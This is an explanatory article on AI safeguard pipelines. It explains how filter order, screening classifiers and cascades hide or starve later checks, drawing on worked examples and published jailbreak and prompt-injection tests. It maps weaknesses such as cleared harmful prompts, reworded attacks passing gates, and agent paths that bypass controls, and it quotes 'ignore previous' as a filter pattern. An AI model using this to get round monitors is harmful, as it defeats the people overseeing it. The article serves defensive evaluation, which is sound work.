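# Safety checks that stop firing because earlier filters catch or clear everything first

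## What a safeguard pipeline is and when a check in it is dead

A safeguard pipeline is the ordered series of checks that a company runs around an AI model to keep people from getting harmful help from it. A check is a component that inspects a request, a response or an action and returns a verdict. It can be a list of forbidden words, a small classifier or a second language model. The main model's own refusals also count as a check. Large providers run several checks at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stack of model refusals, system-level monitors and offline detection. For its earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI had added classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it writes, and automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

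Checks are usually stacked because one may catch what another misses. But they run in order, so a late check receives only what the earlier ones have neither caught nor cleared. If almost nothing is left, the late check almost never fires. Its operators then can't tell from an ordinary log whether it is a useful backup or stopped working months ago.

### One request, from input filter to monitor

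Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a text message that pretends to be from a bank and collects passwords. An input filter, which may be a simple keyword list that takes almost no compute, checks the request first. A classifier then scores the request for harm. If neither stops it, the request reaches the model, which may refuse. If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. Finally, a monitor reviews the exchange, sometimes hours later, and can alert staff. Real pipelines omit or repeat some of these steps.

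*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checks also work on different material. A guard outside the model reads only text and can judge a response only after the model has written it. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, picks up the computation behind each piece of text before the system releases it.

Once a check has a verdict, it can do one of four things: block, clear, escalate or rewrite.

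In a veto pipeline, any check that blocks a request ends its processing, even if all the others would have let it through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards that works this way, so an attack succeeds only if all seven let it through.

A clear is a verdict of "safe" that lets a request skip later checks, whereas an ordinary pass sends it to the next check. An escalation leaves the decision to another check, usually one that takes more resources to run. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for AI agents, blocks, clears or escalates the tool calls that an agent makes. A language model labels each call safe, unsafe or uncertain. Safe calls go ahead, unsafe calls are blocked, and only uncertain calls go to a further tier, where a model assesses whether the call came from the user's wishes or from an attacker's planted instruction.

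Numerical scores allow the same split. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on the score of a probe that needs little compute and sends the cases between them to a language model that needs more. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tried a similar arrangement with Jev, a model that returns a probability for whatever question a developer sets. Prompts with a harm score of 0.9 or more were blocked, and those below 0.3 went to the main model with no later review. Jev also reviewed the model's answers to the prompts in between, which made up only 79 of the 970.

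Some checks only escalate traffic to later checks and never block it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier. Because a flag from the first classifier doesn't cause a refusal by itself, Anthropic can let it flag far more traffic than it would tolerate from a check that refuses requests. A low-compute check used this way is a screening stage, which decides what traffic the later checks receive.

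A check rewrites text when it changes the text and sends it on. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) places gates on the text that passes between the models in a multi-agent system. Each gate compares the text with 20 known attack phrases. It blocks the text if the match is close, rewrites it by keeping only the first two sentences if the match is moderate, and otherwise passes it on unchanged.

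A pipeline can also short-circuit, meaning it skips the remaining checks once one of them has decided. This saves time and money. In the ChannelGuard tests, early blocks made runs under prompt injection (an attack that puts malicious instructions into the text a model reads) about four times faster on one open model and three times faster on another. But nobody learns what the skipped checks would have decided.

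### The same three checks in six orders

An invented example shows the effect of order. A company uses 1,000 harmful requests to test a keyword filter K, a monitor M and a guard model G, which is a language model that only classifies requests. All three score the request itself, so the company can run them in any order. The example leaves out harmless requests and the false alarms they cause.

When each check runs alone on all 1,000 requests, K catches 300, M catches 700 and G catches 960. K and G have 295 catches in common, M and G have 696, K and M have 240, and all three have 238. Adding the three totals, subtracting the three pairwise overlaps and adding back the 238 gives 967 requests that at least one check catches. No check catches the other 33, which is about four times as many as multiplying the three miss rates would predict.

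The company now puts the checks in a row as a veto pipeline with short-circuiting, and counts how often each one fires.

| Order | K fires | M fires | G fires | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, M, G | 300 | 460 | 207 | 967 |
| K, G, M | 300 | 2 | 665 | 967 |
| M, K, G | 60 | 700 | 207 | 967 |
| M, G, K | 3 | 700 | 264 | 967 |
| G, K, M | 5 | 2 | 960 | 967 |
| G, M, K | 3 | 4 | 960 | 967 |

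M is the same monitor in every row. It fires 700 times when placed first and 460 times when placed behind K, because K has already stopped 240 of the requests M would have caught. When G is added between them, K and G together stop 965 requests, and M fires twice.

Reordering the checks doesn't change the total number of requests blocked, provided that one block is enough to stop a request and each check gives the same verdict on a request whatever its position. A check that rewrites text breaks the second condition because the next check then reads different text. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack includes components that alter the prompt, so they treat the same seven components in a different order as a different system.

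Three measures distinguish these counts. The solo catch rate is the share of harmful cases that a check catches when it receives all of them. For M, this is 70%. The conditional catch rate is the share a check catches of the harmful cases that earlier checks let through. For M behind K, this is 460 out of 700, or 66%. Behind K and G, it is 2 out of 35, or 6%. Unique catches are the harmful cases that only one check in the pipeline would catch. M has 2, K has 3 and G has 207, whatever order the checks run in. If the company removes both K and M, it loses 7 catches rather than 5, because K and M both catch two further requests that G misses.

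Someone who reads only the log will overrate the early checks. In the order K, M, G, K looks more valuable than G because it fires 300 times and G fires 207 times, but removing K would lose only 3 catches, compared with 207 for G. M fires 460 times, but G would have caught 458 of those requests right afterward. Dividing credit for shared catches more fairly requires a different calculation from counting firings.

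Measurements on real systems show the same drop in a check's count. Cognetti and Krishnamachari gave 720 harmful prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, which refused or left unanswered 193 of them. With a Jev filter in front that blocked everything scoring 0.5 or higher, 22 of those prompts still reached the model, and it refused 5. Both counts come from the same stored set of responses, so the model had not become any worse at refusing. Its catch rate changed little, from 27% alone to 23% behind the filter, whereas M's rate in the example collapses along with its count. The 23% is rough because it rests on only 22 cases. A low count alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a check does on the cases it still receives.

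The gap between a check's solo and conditional catch rates can also be wide. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran several monitors on 647 harmful requests that were deliberately worded indirectly. Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, flagged 15% of them, but only 4% of the 340 requests that the protected model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered at least once in eight tries. If the model's refusal counts as the earlier check, 15% is the solo rate and 4% is the conditional rate. Other guards did better, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged 59% of all the requests and 55% of those the model answered. When developers publish only a solo rate, readers can't tell how wide the gap is. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the production safeguards and says explicitly that the results measure only one layer.

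Karne argues that catching a request the model would refuse anyway adds nothing. This is true if we count only unique catches, and only while the model keeps refusing such requests.

### Dead, dominated, dormant and broken

A dominated check has no unique catches, or almost none, on a stated set of cases. K and M are both dominated on the company's 1,000 requests. A different mix of attacks can change the result. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a filter that looks for improbable strings of text blocked all 100 prompts that carried a machine-made suffix of odd characters, but none of the 100 prompts that an attack algorithm had assembled from fluent sentences. Anyone who tested only the fluent prompts would have found no unique catches for that filter.

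A check is dead if it cannot change the outcome for any input, given the checks ahead of it. If the company adds a second keyword list behind K and every term on it is already on K's list, the second list is dead because K has already blocked everything it would block. Comparing the two lists is enough to show this, without a test set. Even a long log with no catches cannot prove that a check is dead, because the next request might be the exception. M is not dead even in last place, because it still makes its 2 catches. A dead check can also start to fire if an earlier check fails, as the second list would if K crashed and let everything through.

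A dormant check is a dominated check that works and would catch cases if another check failed. M is dormant. If a faulty update made G approve every request, K would still catch 300 of the 1,000 and M would catch another 460, for a total of 760. A company that had removed M because it fired only twice would catch only K's 300. K is also a backup, but a smaller one, because with G down it adds only 60 to the 700 that M catches.

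In the ChannelGuard tests, Hossain and colleagues sent 90 attacks through tool outputs and stored memory to a system running on Llama-3.1-8B. Without the gates, the model handled all 90 safely. When they ran the same attacks on the same model with the gates on, the gates blocked all 90 and the model was credited with none, because the study credits each run to the first layer that stopped it. On this evidence, the model's own resistance had become dormant and would matter again if someone removed the gates.

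A broken check misses harmful cases it was built to catch, even when it receives them. How soon anyone notices depends on the check's position in the pipeline. If the order is K, M, G and M starts returning "safe" for everything, M's count drops from 460 to 0 and G's rises from 207 to 665, which is hard to overlook. If the order is K, G, M, the same fault only lowers M's count from 2 to 0 and the total from 967 to 965, so the company still believes M can back up G. If G then fails, the company catches 300 requests instead of the 760 it expected.

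Whether a filter is broken depends on what it was built to catch. The filter that missed every fluent prompt was looking for improbable text, so those misses show a limit of its design and do not make it broken. Another check in the same stack, a statistic meant to flag anomalous tokens, blocked nothing in any of the three attack classes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried, including odd suffixes, even when no other check ran before it. It seems fair to call that check broken at the threshold tested.

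A log with zero firings fits all four descriptions, and more than one can apply to the same check. "Dominated" describes a check's results on a set of cases, while "dormant" and "broken" describe what it does when a harmful case reaches it. The count may also be zero because the harmful cases took another route. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an AI agent can act on a computer system. A gateway in front of remote tools checks the calls that go through it, but the agent's code can also open a network connection directly. By the paper's analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every control outside the operating system's kernel.

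The check may also never have run. A rule that Zhang and colleagues evaluate at the 64th piece of generated text does not run on a shorter answer. They therefore record whether each request completed the evaluation, never reached it, or had the execution fail. A count of firings does not distinguish these outcomes.

Two of the ChannelGuard gates blocked nothing at the default setting. Both sit late in the pipeline, one of them checking the combined answers just before the final reply. When Hossain and colleagues removed either gate, the success rate of prompt injection did not change on the two open models, so both gates are dominated for that attack on those models. A simple malfunction is unlikely, because they use the same matching rule as the gates that fire often. But reworded attacks still succeeded in 57% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. Those attacks reached the final answer,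 so the last gate presumably received harmful text and let it through.

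## How an earlier block hides the checks behind it

In the example with three checks, the company blocked 967 harmful requests whichever of the six possible orders the checks ran in. The order doesn't change the total in any veto pipeline whose checks meet a few conditions.

### Why order doesn't change what gets blocked

We number the checks from 1 to n and write Bᵢ for the set of all requests that check i would block if it received them. We assume that each check is a fixed function of the request, so it gives the same verdict on the same text wherever it is in the sequence and whatever happened before.

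If a request belongs to none of the sets, every check passes it and the user gets an answer. Otherwise, the request passes through the pipeline until it reaches the first check that would block it, and that check blocks it. The pipeline therefore blocks every request that at least one check would block, which is the union B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ. Reordering the checks doesn't change this union.

The same argument applies to harmless requests. A pipeline refuses every harmless request that any of its checks would block, so moving an oversensitive check to the back doesn't reduce false alarms for users. Alotaibi and Ahmed count a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter or the model refused it, because the difference doesn't matter to the user.

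The order of the checks affects which one gets credit for a catch. A check gets credit only for cases that no earlier check catches, so each caught case is credited to exactly one check. Reordering the checks doesn't change which cases are caught overall, so any catch that a check gains by moving forward is one that another check loses.

The Jev results illustrate this. The filter blocked 698 harmful prompts and the small model behind it refused 5, which makes 703. If we credit the model first, it gets all 193 of its refusals and the filter gets the other 510, which again makes 703. The 188 prompts that both would stop simply change hands. On the 250 harmless prompts, Cognetti and Krishnamachari found no overlap at all. The filter blocked 24 and the model refused three others, so the false refusals added up to 27, even though nearly all of the model's refusals of harmful prompts were duplicates.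 (One of the three "refusals" was really an answer, about pineapples joining political parties, that a keyword detector misread.)

Database engineers and medical statisticians have both found that the order of checks can matter even when it doesn't change the final result. Babu, Motwani and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters*, studied filters that each drop some items from a stream of data. In their example, the same items pass all four filters in any order, but three of the orders take 20, 18 and 16 lookups. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, considered medical tests where a single positive result is enough to treat the patient. The order of the tests affects their expected cost and the harm they do to patients, but not the value of the diagnosis.

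Böttcher and Felder's formulas assume that tests err independently. Safety checks often fail on the same cases, but the argument about order still holds. Although shared failures shrink the set of cases that at least one check flags, that set is the same whatever order the checks run in.

### Where the argument stops working

A rate limit is the simplest exception. Its result depends on earlier requests as well as the current one, so the order of the checks can change what the pipeline blocks. Suppose a company allows five requests per second and also runs a keyword filter. A user sends ten requests within one second, and only the first five contain a banned phrase. If the rate limit comes first, it rejects the last five and passes the first five to the filter, which blocks them, so the user gets no answers. If the filter comes first, it blocks the first five before the rate limit counts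 them. The last five are then within the limit, and the user gets answers to all of them.

The argument also fails if a check lets traffic skip later checks or changes the text they receive. It can fail too if a check passes everything when it runs out of time and its place in the order affects how much time it has.

Output filters read the response, not the request. If the model always gives the same response to the same request, the filter's verdict still depends only on the request, and the argument covers it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari met this condition by having the model pick its most likely next word at every step and by storing the responses. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the argument holds for the chance of a block, not for each individual request, provided that a check's position doesn't affect the odds.

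### How a later check runs out of cases

Suppose a gateway rejects every prompt longer than 4,000 characters, and a later check blocks prompts longer than 8,000. The later check never fires, because the gateway has already rejected every prompt it would block. Engineers can also prove that a check will never fire in a more complicated list of rules.

More often, the later check would block some requests that the earlier ones would pass, but few or none of these requests have arrived yet. M, the monitor in the example, is close to this case when it runs after K and G.

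A change in traffic can't make the 8,000-character check start firing again while the gateway keeps its limit, but it can make M do so overnight. This could happen if attackers find a wording that G misses and M doesn't, or if the company opens its chatbot to speakers of another language. M would then be the only check between those requests and an answer, after a long period when nobody had much reason to look at it.

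A change to the earlier checks can make either one start firing. If an engineer raises the gateway's limit to 20,000 characters so that customers can paste in contracts, the dead check will fire on prompts between 8,000 and 20,000 characters, many of which will be those contracts.

### A pattern filter in front of Gemini

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tests what a commercial model adds behind a simple text filter. It uses five of the ten risk categories that OWASP, a community security project, lists for language-model applications: jailbreaks, disclosure of sensitive data, tools that anyone can reach, leaks of the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), and requests that run up costs.

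Four of the five targets, L0 to L3, are small programs that imitate a chatbot without using a language model. L0 has no defenses. L1 has only a pattern filter, which compares each request with eight text patterns, such as "ignore previous", and returns a fixed refusal if one matches. L2 has only budget controls, which cap the length of the response, allow a single model name and limit each internet address to five requests per second. L3 combines L1's filter and L2's budget controls, requires a login before anyone can list its tools, and removes credentials and personal data from prompts and responses. L4 puts the L3 defenses in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

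Maiorano used two sets of attacks. The first has 17 probes: six jailbreaks, two attempts to leak the system prompt, and three probes for each of the other categories. A scanner sends each probe to several addresses on a target and records a finding whenever the target behaves unsafely, so one probe can produce several findings. Ten runs on each of the four imitation targets gave identical counts. The second set has 60 attack templates from the same categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each, 300 in all, and Maiorano then measured how many requests each target blocked.

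| Target | Defenses | Findings from 17 probes | Templates blocked, of 60 | Paraphrases blocked, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 | Pattern filter | 25 | 6 | 5 |
| L2 | Budget controls | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| L3 | Both, plus tool login and data removal | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| L4 | As L3, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | not reported | 6 | 5 |

The pattern filter looks much better on the 17 probes than on the 60 templates. It removed every jailbreak and prompt-leak finding in the first set, but blocked only 4 of the 20 jailbreak templates and 2 of the 8 prompt-leak templates in the second. With paraphrases, its block rate fell from 20% to 5% for jailbreaks and from 25% to zero for prompt leaks. Some of this drop is built into the test, because Gemini was instructed to avoid the original attack's trigger words, though attackers can do the same.

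The Gemini target had the same block rate as the pattern filter alone in every category. The filter runs first, so the six templates it blocked never reached Gemini. The other 54 reached Gemini, and the test recorded no refusals among them.

Gemini added no measured catches on this set of attacks, but Maiorano is careful not to conclude that its safety training is useless here. The result doesn't show whether Gemini would have refused the six templates that the filter blocked. If it would have, those refusals would matter as soon as the filter failed; otherwise, the company has no backup for those six. Only a run without the filter could settle this. Maiorano didn't do one, arguing that switching off production filters on a real Gemini endpoint would take more engineering work than the evidence justified.

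Even the zero for the other 54 templates is doubtful. The test counts a refusal only if the response contains the phrase "cannot help with that" or the server returns one of two error codes, so if Gemini declined in other words, the test counted an answer. In an earlier run on 25 of the templates, Gemini seemed to block more than the filter did, which Maiorano attributes to sampling noise. But any extra refusals in that run should have appeared again in the full set, unless Gemini answered differently the second time or the counting rule had changed. The rule did change at some point. An early version counted any response containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and Maiorano dropped it because the L3 program uses those words in its harmless replies. Also, a third of the templates concern tools and costs, where a model may have nothing to refuse.

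### A rate limit mistaken for a safeguard

L2 has no control against disclosing sensitive data, yet its findings in that category fell from 9 to 0. The probes for this flaw send several requests in a row, and the rate limit cut them off before the step that leaks the data. The program would still have leaked it to anyone who sent the requests more slowly.

The limit also removed all 12 jailbreak findings and all 3 prompt-leak findings, although Maiorano had predicted that these attacks would get through. All 17 probes came from one address in a single session, so a harmless-looking burst from one probe could use up the allowance for the next. A company reading only the totals would see that L2 cut the findings from 40 to 6 and might well decide that budget controls are its best protection. Maiorano warns that if the company later lifted the limit for heavy users, it would unknowingly bring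 back a disclosure risk.

The same rate limit spoiled the first attempt at the paraphrase test. The test sent 360 requests in quick succession, and L2 and L3 appeared to block 98% to 100% of them. Nearly all of these blocks were rate-limit errors, which had nothing to do with the content of the requests and hid the other checks. Maiorano then added a 300-millisecond pause between requests, which kept the traffic under the limit. The block rate on the original templates fell to 0% for L2 and 10% for L3, and all of that 10% came from the pattern filter.

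The payment-card industry requires merchants who handle card data to have an approved company scan their systems for security flaws. An intrusion-prevention system, which cuts off suspicious traffic, may block the scan. When it does, the PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Program Guide* (2010) requires the scanning company to fail the scan as inconclusive, because any flaws behind the block stay uncorrected and attackers may exploit them if the prevention system changes or fails. Merchants are to set that system to log the scanner's traffic without acting on it. By this standard, the first results for L2 and L3 were not evidence of safety.

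### The model's refusal as an earlier check

An output filter checks what the model writes, so it can catch harmful text only if the model produces some. Each time the model refuses, the filter has one fewer case to catch.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* gives figures on how an earlier block hides later checks. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells products for protecting AI systems. It finished its tests before March 10, 2025, so the results describe old models and filters. The team tested three unnamed cloud platforms with 123 jailbreak prompts, all of which had worked on some model before. Each platform ran the same language model, with every filter at its strictest setting.

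With the input filters switched off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 prompts. That left 14 for the output filters, which caught 9, 13 and 8 on the three platforms. These catches are only 7%, 11% and 7% of all 123 prompts, and an operator who saw only those percentages might consider removing the output filters. But they are 64%, 93% and 57% of the 14 prompts that were left to catch. Fourteen cases are too few to rank the platforms, but enough to show that the first set of percentages badly understates what the filters can do.

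With the input filters on and the output filters off, no harmful answer got through on the second and third platforms. The input filters blocked 112 and 114 prompts respectively, and the model handled the rest safely. An output filter would have had no harmful answers to catch there, so even the one that caught 13 of 14 in the other test would have stayed dormant.

The article has some inconsistencies. Another of its tables lists only 2, 1 and 0 catches by the output filters. The text describes these as catches on prompts that had got past the input filter, which would fit the pattern well, but it also says the output test was run with input filtering disabled, so it isn't clear which run the numbers come from. For the first platform, the article reports 65 input blocks out of 123 and then 51 misses, where there should be 58. The case for a masked output filter rests on the refusal counts,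 which do add up.

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers newer and cleaner evidence. The team works at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, and tested Microsoft's own filter. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, many of them harmful, and collected responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 with no outside filter running. People then labeled every response and found only 46 of the 1,250 harmful. Hu and colleagues think this is mostly due to the models' own training.

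A filter on the responses caught 16 of the 46 harmful answers when it worked alone. A filter on the prompts prevented 30, and the two together prevented 34. The response filter therefore catches only 4 when it works behind the prompt filter, which has already stopped the other 12. It also raises fewer false alarms there, blocking 25 useful answers instead of 104. In both cases, about six useful answers are lost for each harmful one stopped, so the drop from 16 catches to 4 doesn't by itself make the filter's tradeoff worse.

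The response filter missed 30 of the 46 harmful responses even when it received the model's output directly. A log from the full pipeline would not show this, because there are so few harmful responses that the filter would rarely fire even if it caught most of them. Existing test collections also contain few responses that are really harmful, so *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, includes 1,300 pairs of prompts and responses made specifically for cases where the model's refusal has failed.

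### What a company loses when the wrong check blocks

A block affects the user the same way whichever check makes it, but the difference often matters to the company, because a check may trigger other things when it fires.

Suppose that when M blocks a request, it also alerts the security team and adds a strike to the user's account, while K only returns a standard refusal. M raises 700 alerts on the company's 1,000 harmful requests when it runs first, but only 2 when it runs after K and G. The total number of blocks stays the same, so a manager who looks only at that total has no reason to notice the difference.

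Maiorano measured one version of this loss. Many network security tools check only the status code of a response. The pattern filter on L1 sends its refusals with code 200, which normally means success. The filter removed all the jailbreak findings, but a score based on error codes stayed at 0, the same as for the target with no defenses. The score rose to 9 only on the targets with budget controls, which return proper error codes. If a filter like the one on L1 runs before a control that returns an error, a jailbreak attempt that used to set off an alarm no longer does.

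Lost strikes matter because they affect what the user can do next. Suppose the company suspends an account after three strikes from M. Someone tries 40 versions of the same request for a phishing message, and K and G stop the first 39. M never fires, so the account stays open, and no check catches the fortieth version. If M had come first, the account might have been suspended after the first few attempts. The order argument applies to a fixed set of requests, but a suspension changes which requests arrive. The company could count blocks by any check as strikes, but a crude keyword list would then get many innocent people suspended, which is a fair reason to tie the penalty to M.

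K's blocks also hide cases from human reviewers if those reviewers see only what M flags. K's record of a matched keyword gives reviewers less information than a monitor's report on the whole conversation would.

Finally, an earlier block leaves gaps in the later check's training data. Teams often improve a classifier by training it on hand-corrected examples from its own log. Behind K, M's log contains no requests with K's keywords, so a new version of M trained on that log may become worse at exactly the cases where it is supposed to back up K. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in measuring accuracy. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, report that when doctors give a later test only to some patients because of an earlier result, accuracy estimates that ignore this selection are generally biased. The size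 of the bias depends partly on how common the disease is and how closely the two tests agree.

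## How screening and rewriting stages starve later checks

When an early check blocks a harmful request, later checks don't run on it, but the user still gets no answer. A screening stage keeps requests from later checks by clearing them. If it clears a harmful request by mistake, the stronger check never runs, and the user may get the harmful answer.

### The cap on what a later check can catch

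Suppose the company in the earlier example finds that running G, its guard model, on every request takes too much compute. It removes K and M and puts a small classifier, S, in front of G. S can't refuse anything. It sends most requests straight to the main model and escalates the rest to G, which blocks or passes them. The example leaves out the main model's own refusals.

The pipeline now stops a harmful request only if S escalates it and G then blocks it. The overall catch rate, which machine-learning engineers call recall, is therefore a product:

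overall catch rate = share of harmful requests S escalates × G's catch rate on those requests

The later check, G, can catch only the harmful requests that the screening stage, S, escalates, so the overall catch rate can't exceed S's escalation rate, however good G is. G catches 960 of the 1,000 harmful test requests when it receives them all. If S escalates 900 and G catches the same 96% of those, the total is 864. A perfect replacement for G would raise it only to 900.

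G's catch rate on the escalated requests may differ from 96%. If all 40 of its misses are among the 100 requests that S clears, G catches all 900 of the others. If all 40 are among the 900, it catches 860. Since S and G together block only what both would flag, they catch the most when they miss the same requests. In a veto pipeline, by contrast, a second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Requiring both S and G to flag a request also reduces false alarms, which is one reason to use a screen besides saving compute.

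The losses compound if the company adds more screens. Three screens in a row that each escalate 95% of the harmful requests they receive would pass on only about 86% of the original harmful requests.

Testing G alone can't reveal the 100 harmful requests that S cleared. If the company sends all 1,000 harmful requests straight to G, it measures 96%. If it finds all the harmful requests in G's production log and checks G's verdicts on them, it again gets 96%, because the log covers only the 900 that S escalated. Both results are correct for G, but neither reflects the loss at S. To find that loss, the company has to send test cases through the whole pipeline or run G on a sample of what S cleared. The share of all traffic that S escalates is easy to get from a log, but it mostly reflects how S treats harmless requests, which make up the great majority of traffic.

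### A risk gate that cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, describe a defense that paraphrased the user's message, wrapped it in markers, and instructed the model to treat everything inside them as data. To avoid rewriting harmless requests, they added a classifier that scored each prompt first, and the defense rewrote only those flagged as risky. They later removed this classifier.

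The team tested the design on 300 harmful behaviors from HarmBench, a public test set. The classifier cleared 116 of them, which then reached the model with no added defense. These 116 accounted for 73% of successful attacks, so a cleared prompt was about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one.

The gate may not fully explain that ratio. Prompts that get past a classifier may also get past the model, which might have answered many of them even after rewriting. But when the team wrapped every prompt, with no gate or paraphrasing, attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 26.3% under the gated design, and 7.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 14.7%. The gated design used the same kind of wrapping plus paraphrasing, so the gate is the most likely cause of the difference, unless the paraphrasing helped attacks succeed.

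The final design rewrites every request. It replaces the paraphrasing with a safety reminder and has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context before releasing it. Attack success fell to 9.7% on Qwen and 4.0% on Llama, but a good part of the drop comes from the rereading. Bayoumi and colleagues estimate that the rates would be 18.3% and 6.0% without it.

Removing the gate also brought back the false refusals it was meant to prevent. On 250 harmless prompts worded to look harmful, the false refusal rate rose from 9.6% with no defense to 19.6% on Qwen, and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, mostly because of the rewriting. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, so the rise there would be smaller.

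All these attack figures come from single attempts. When an attacker had ten tries at each behavior, the final design failed on 45.0% of behaviors on Qwen. The team didn't run this test on the gated design, which would probably have done worse because an attacker who finds one wording that the gate clears bypasses the rewriting.

### Cascades that escalate only uncertain cases

In some pipelines, the first stage blocks some cases, clears others, and escalates only those in between. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that works this way within a single classifier. An ordinary linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. The new probe starts with that sum and can then add a term built from products of two activations, another from products of three, and so on up to five.

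After each term, the probe converts its running total into a probability of harm, *p*, and compares it with a threshold, *τ*, between 0 and 0.5. If *p* is at most *τ* or at least 1 − *τ*, the probe stops and returns its classification. Otherwise it computes the next term. With *τ* at 0.1, for example, the probe computes a second term for a prompt that scores 0.6 after the first, but stops and classifies a prompt that scores 0.04 as harmless.

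A confident error is therefore final. If the linear part gives a harmful prompt a score of 0.04, the later terms can't correct the score, even if they would have easily classified the prompt as harmful. A harmless prompt that scores 0.97 likewise stays flagged.

The formula for S and G needs one more term here, because the first stage now makes catches of its own:

overall catch rate = share blocked at once + (share escalated × later check's catch rate on those cases)

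Suppose S blocks 600 of the 1,000 harmful requests, escalates 300 and clears 100. If G catches 96% of the 300, it adds 288, for a total of 888. The cap is still 900, because the 100 cleared requests never reach G. G now catches a third of what it did when S escalated everything it flagged. This kind of cascade can also catch more than G would alone, because S may block some requests that G would miss.

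Oldfield and colleagues found that on a set of harmful and harmless prompts, their cascade often did about as well as the full probe while using little more computation than the linear part. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. But on Gemma 3 27B, the model used for this test, the full probe's best version scored only 88.9 against 88.0 for a linear probe, so stopping early could lower the cascade's score only a little. The F1 score also doesn't distinguish confident errors from close calls.

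Figures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* suggest how large the loss could get with a badly chosen first stage. One simple probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks and 99% of such requests inside huge prompts full of computer code. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that could serve as the second stage, missed only 6% of the long prompts. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage, so many of the long prompts probably got low scores, and a cascade built on this probe would have cleared them without running Flash.

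The team chose a different probe, which looks for the highest-scoring stretch of text and missed 3% of the long attacks. A cascade that sent 8% of cases from this probe to Flash had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean the cascade caught more attacks. The paper also reports a lower miss rate than for Flash alone, which is possible because the probe can flag attacks without consulting Flash.

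### Two-stage classifiers in deployed systems

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe three successive systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first runs one classifier on every conversation, and the other two screen conversations first. Paid testers attacked all three systems. The table gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

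| System | Traffic escalated | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier on everything | none | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | about 10% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a classifier | about 5.5% | 198,000 | 1 |

This is the right kind of test for finding a screen's losses, because every attack enters at the front and anything the screen misses counts against the system. The results show no sign that either screen made the system easier to break. But the counts of one, two and five vulnerabilities are so small that a moderate loss could easily go undetected. The systems also used different classifiers, and the last one protected a different model. Expert attackers outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a field) for the second system.

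The paper's main text gives no catch rate for either stage at its operating threshold. It reports only that Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold to flag "the vast majority" of examples from internal attack exercises. For a probe like the one in the third system, about 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attacks succeeded. That isn't the screen's miss rate, because attacks the model refused also count as failed, and because the researchers set the probe's threshold much higher for that test than a screen would need.

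In the third system, the probe still affects the verdict after it escalates a conversation. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, so a low probe score can offset a moderately high classifier score. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, or about one in 110 of the requests the probe escalated.

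Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable has extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Running the same attacks on both versions would show the combined effect of these extra safeguards, but not which attacks each stage missed.

OpenAI has used a screen that looks for a topic instead of an attack. In a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI describes the first tier of one system as a fast classifier that checks whether content is related to biology. Classification that takes more compute follows only when necessary. Recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing harmful intent, so such a screen may send nearly all plainly worded attacks to the next check. It is more likely to miss attacks that disguise the subject. OpenAI's *Technical report Research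 Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a similar arrangement, in which smaller, faster classifiers select what goes to Safety Reasoner, a model that OpenAI uses internally to assess content.

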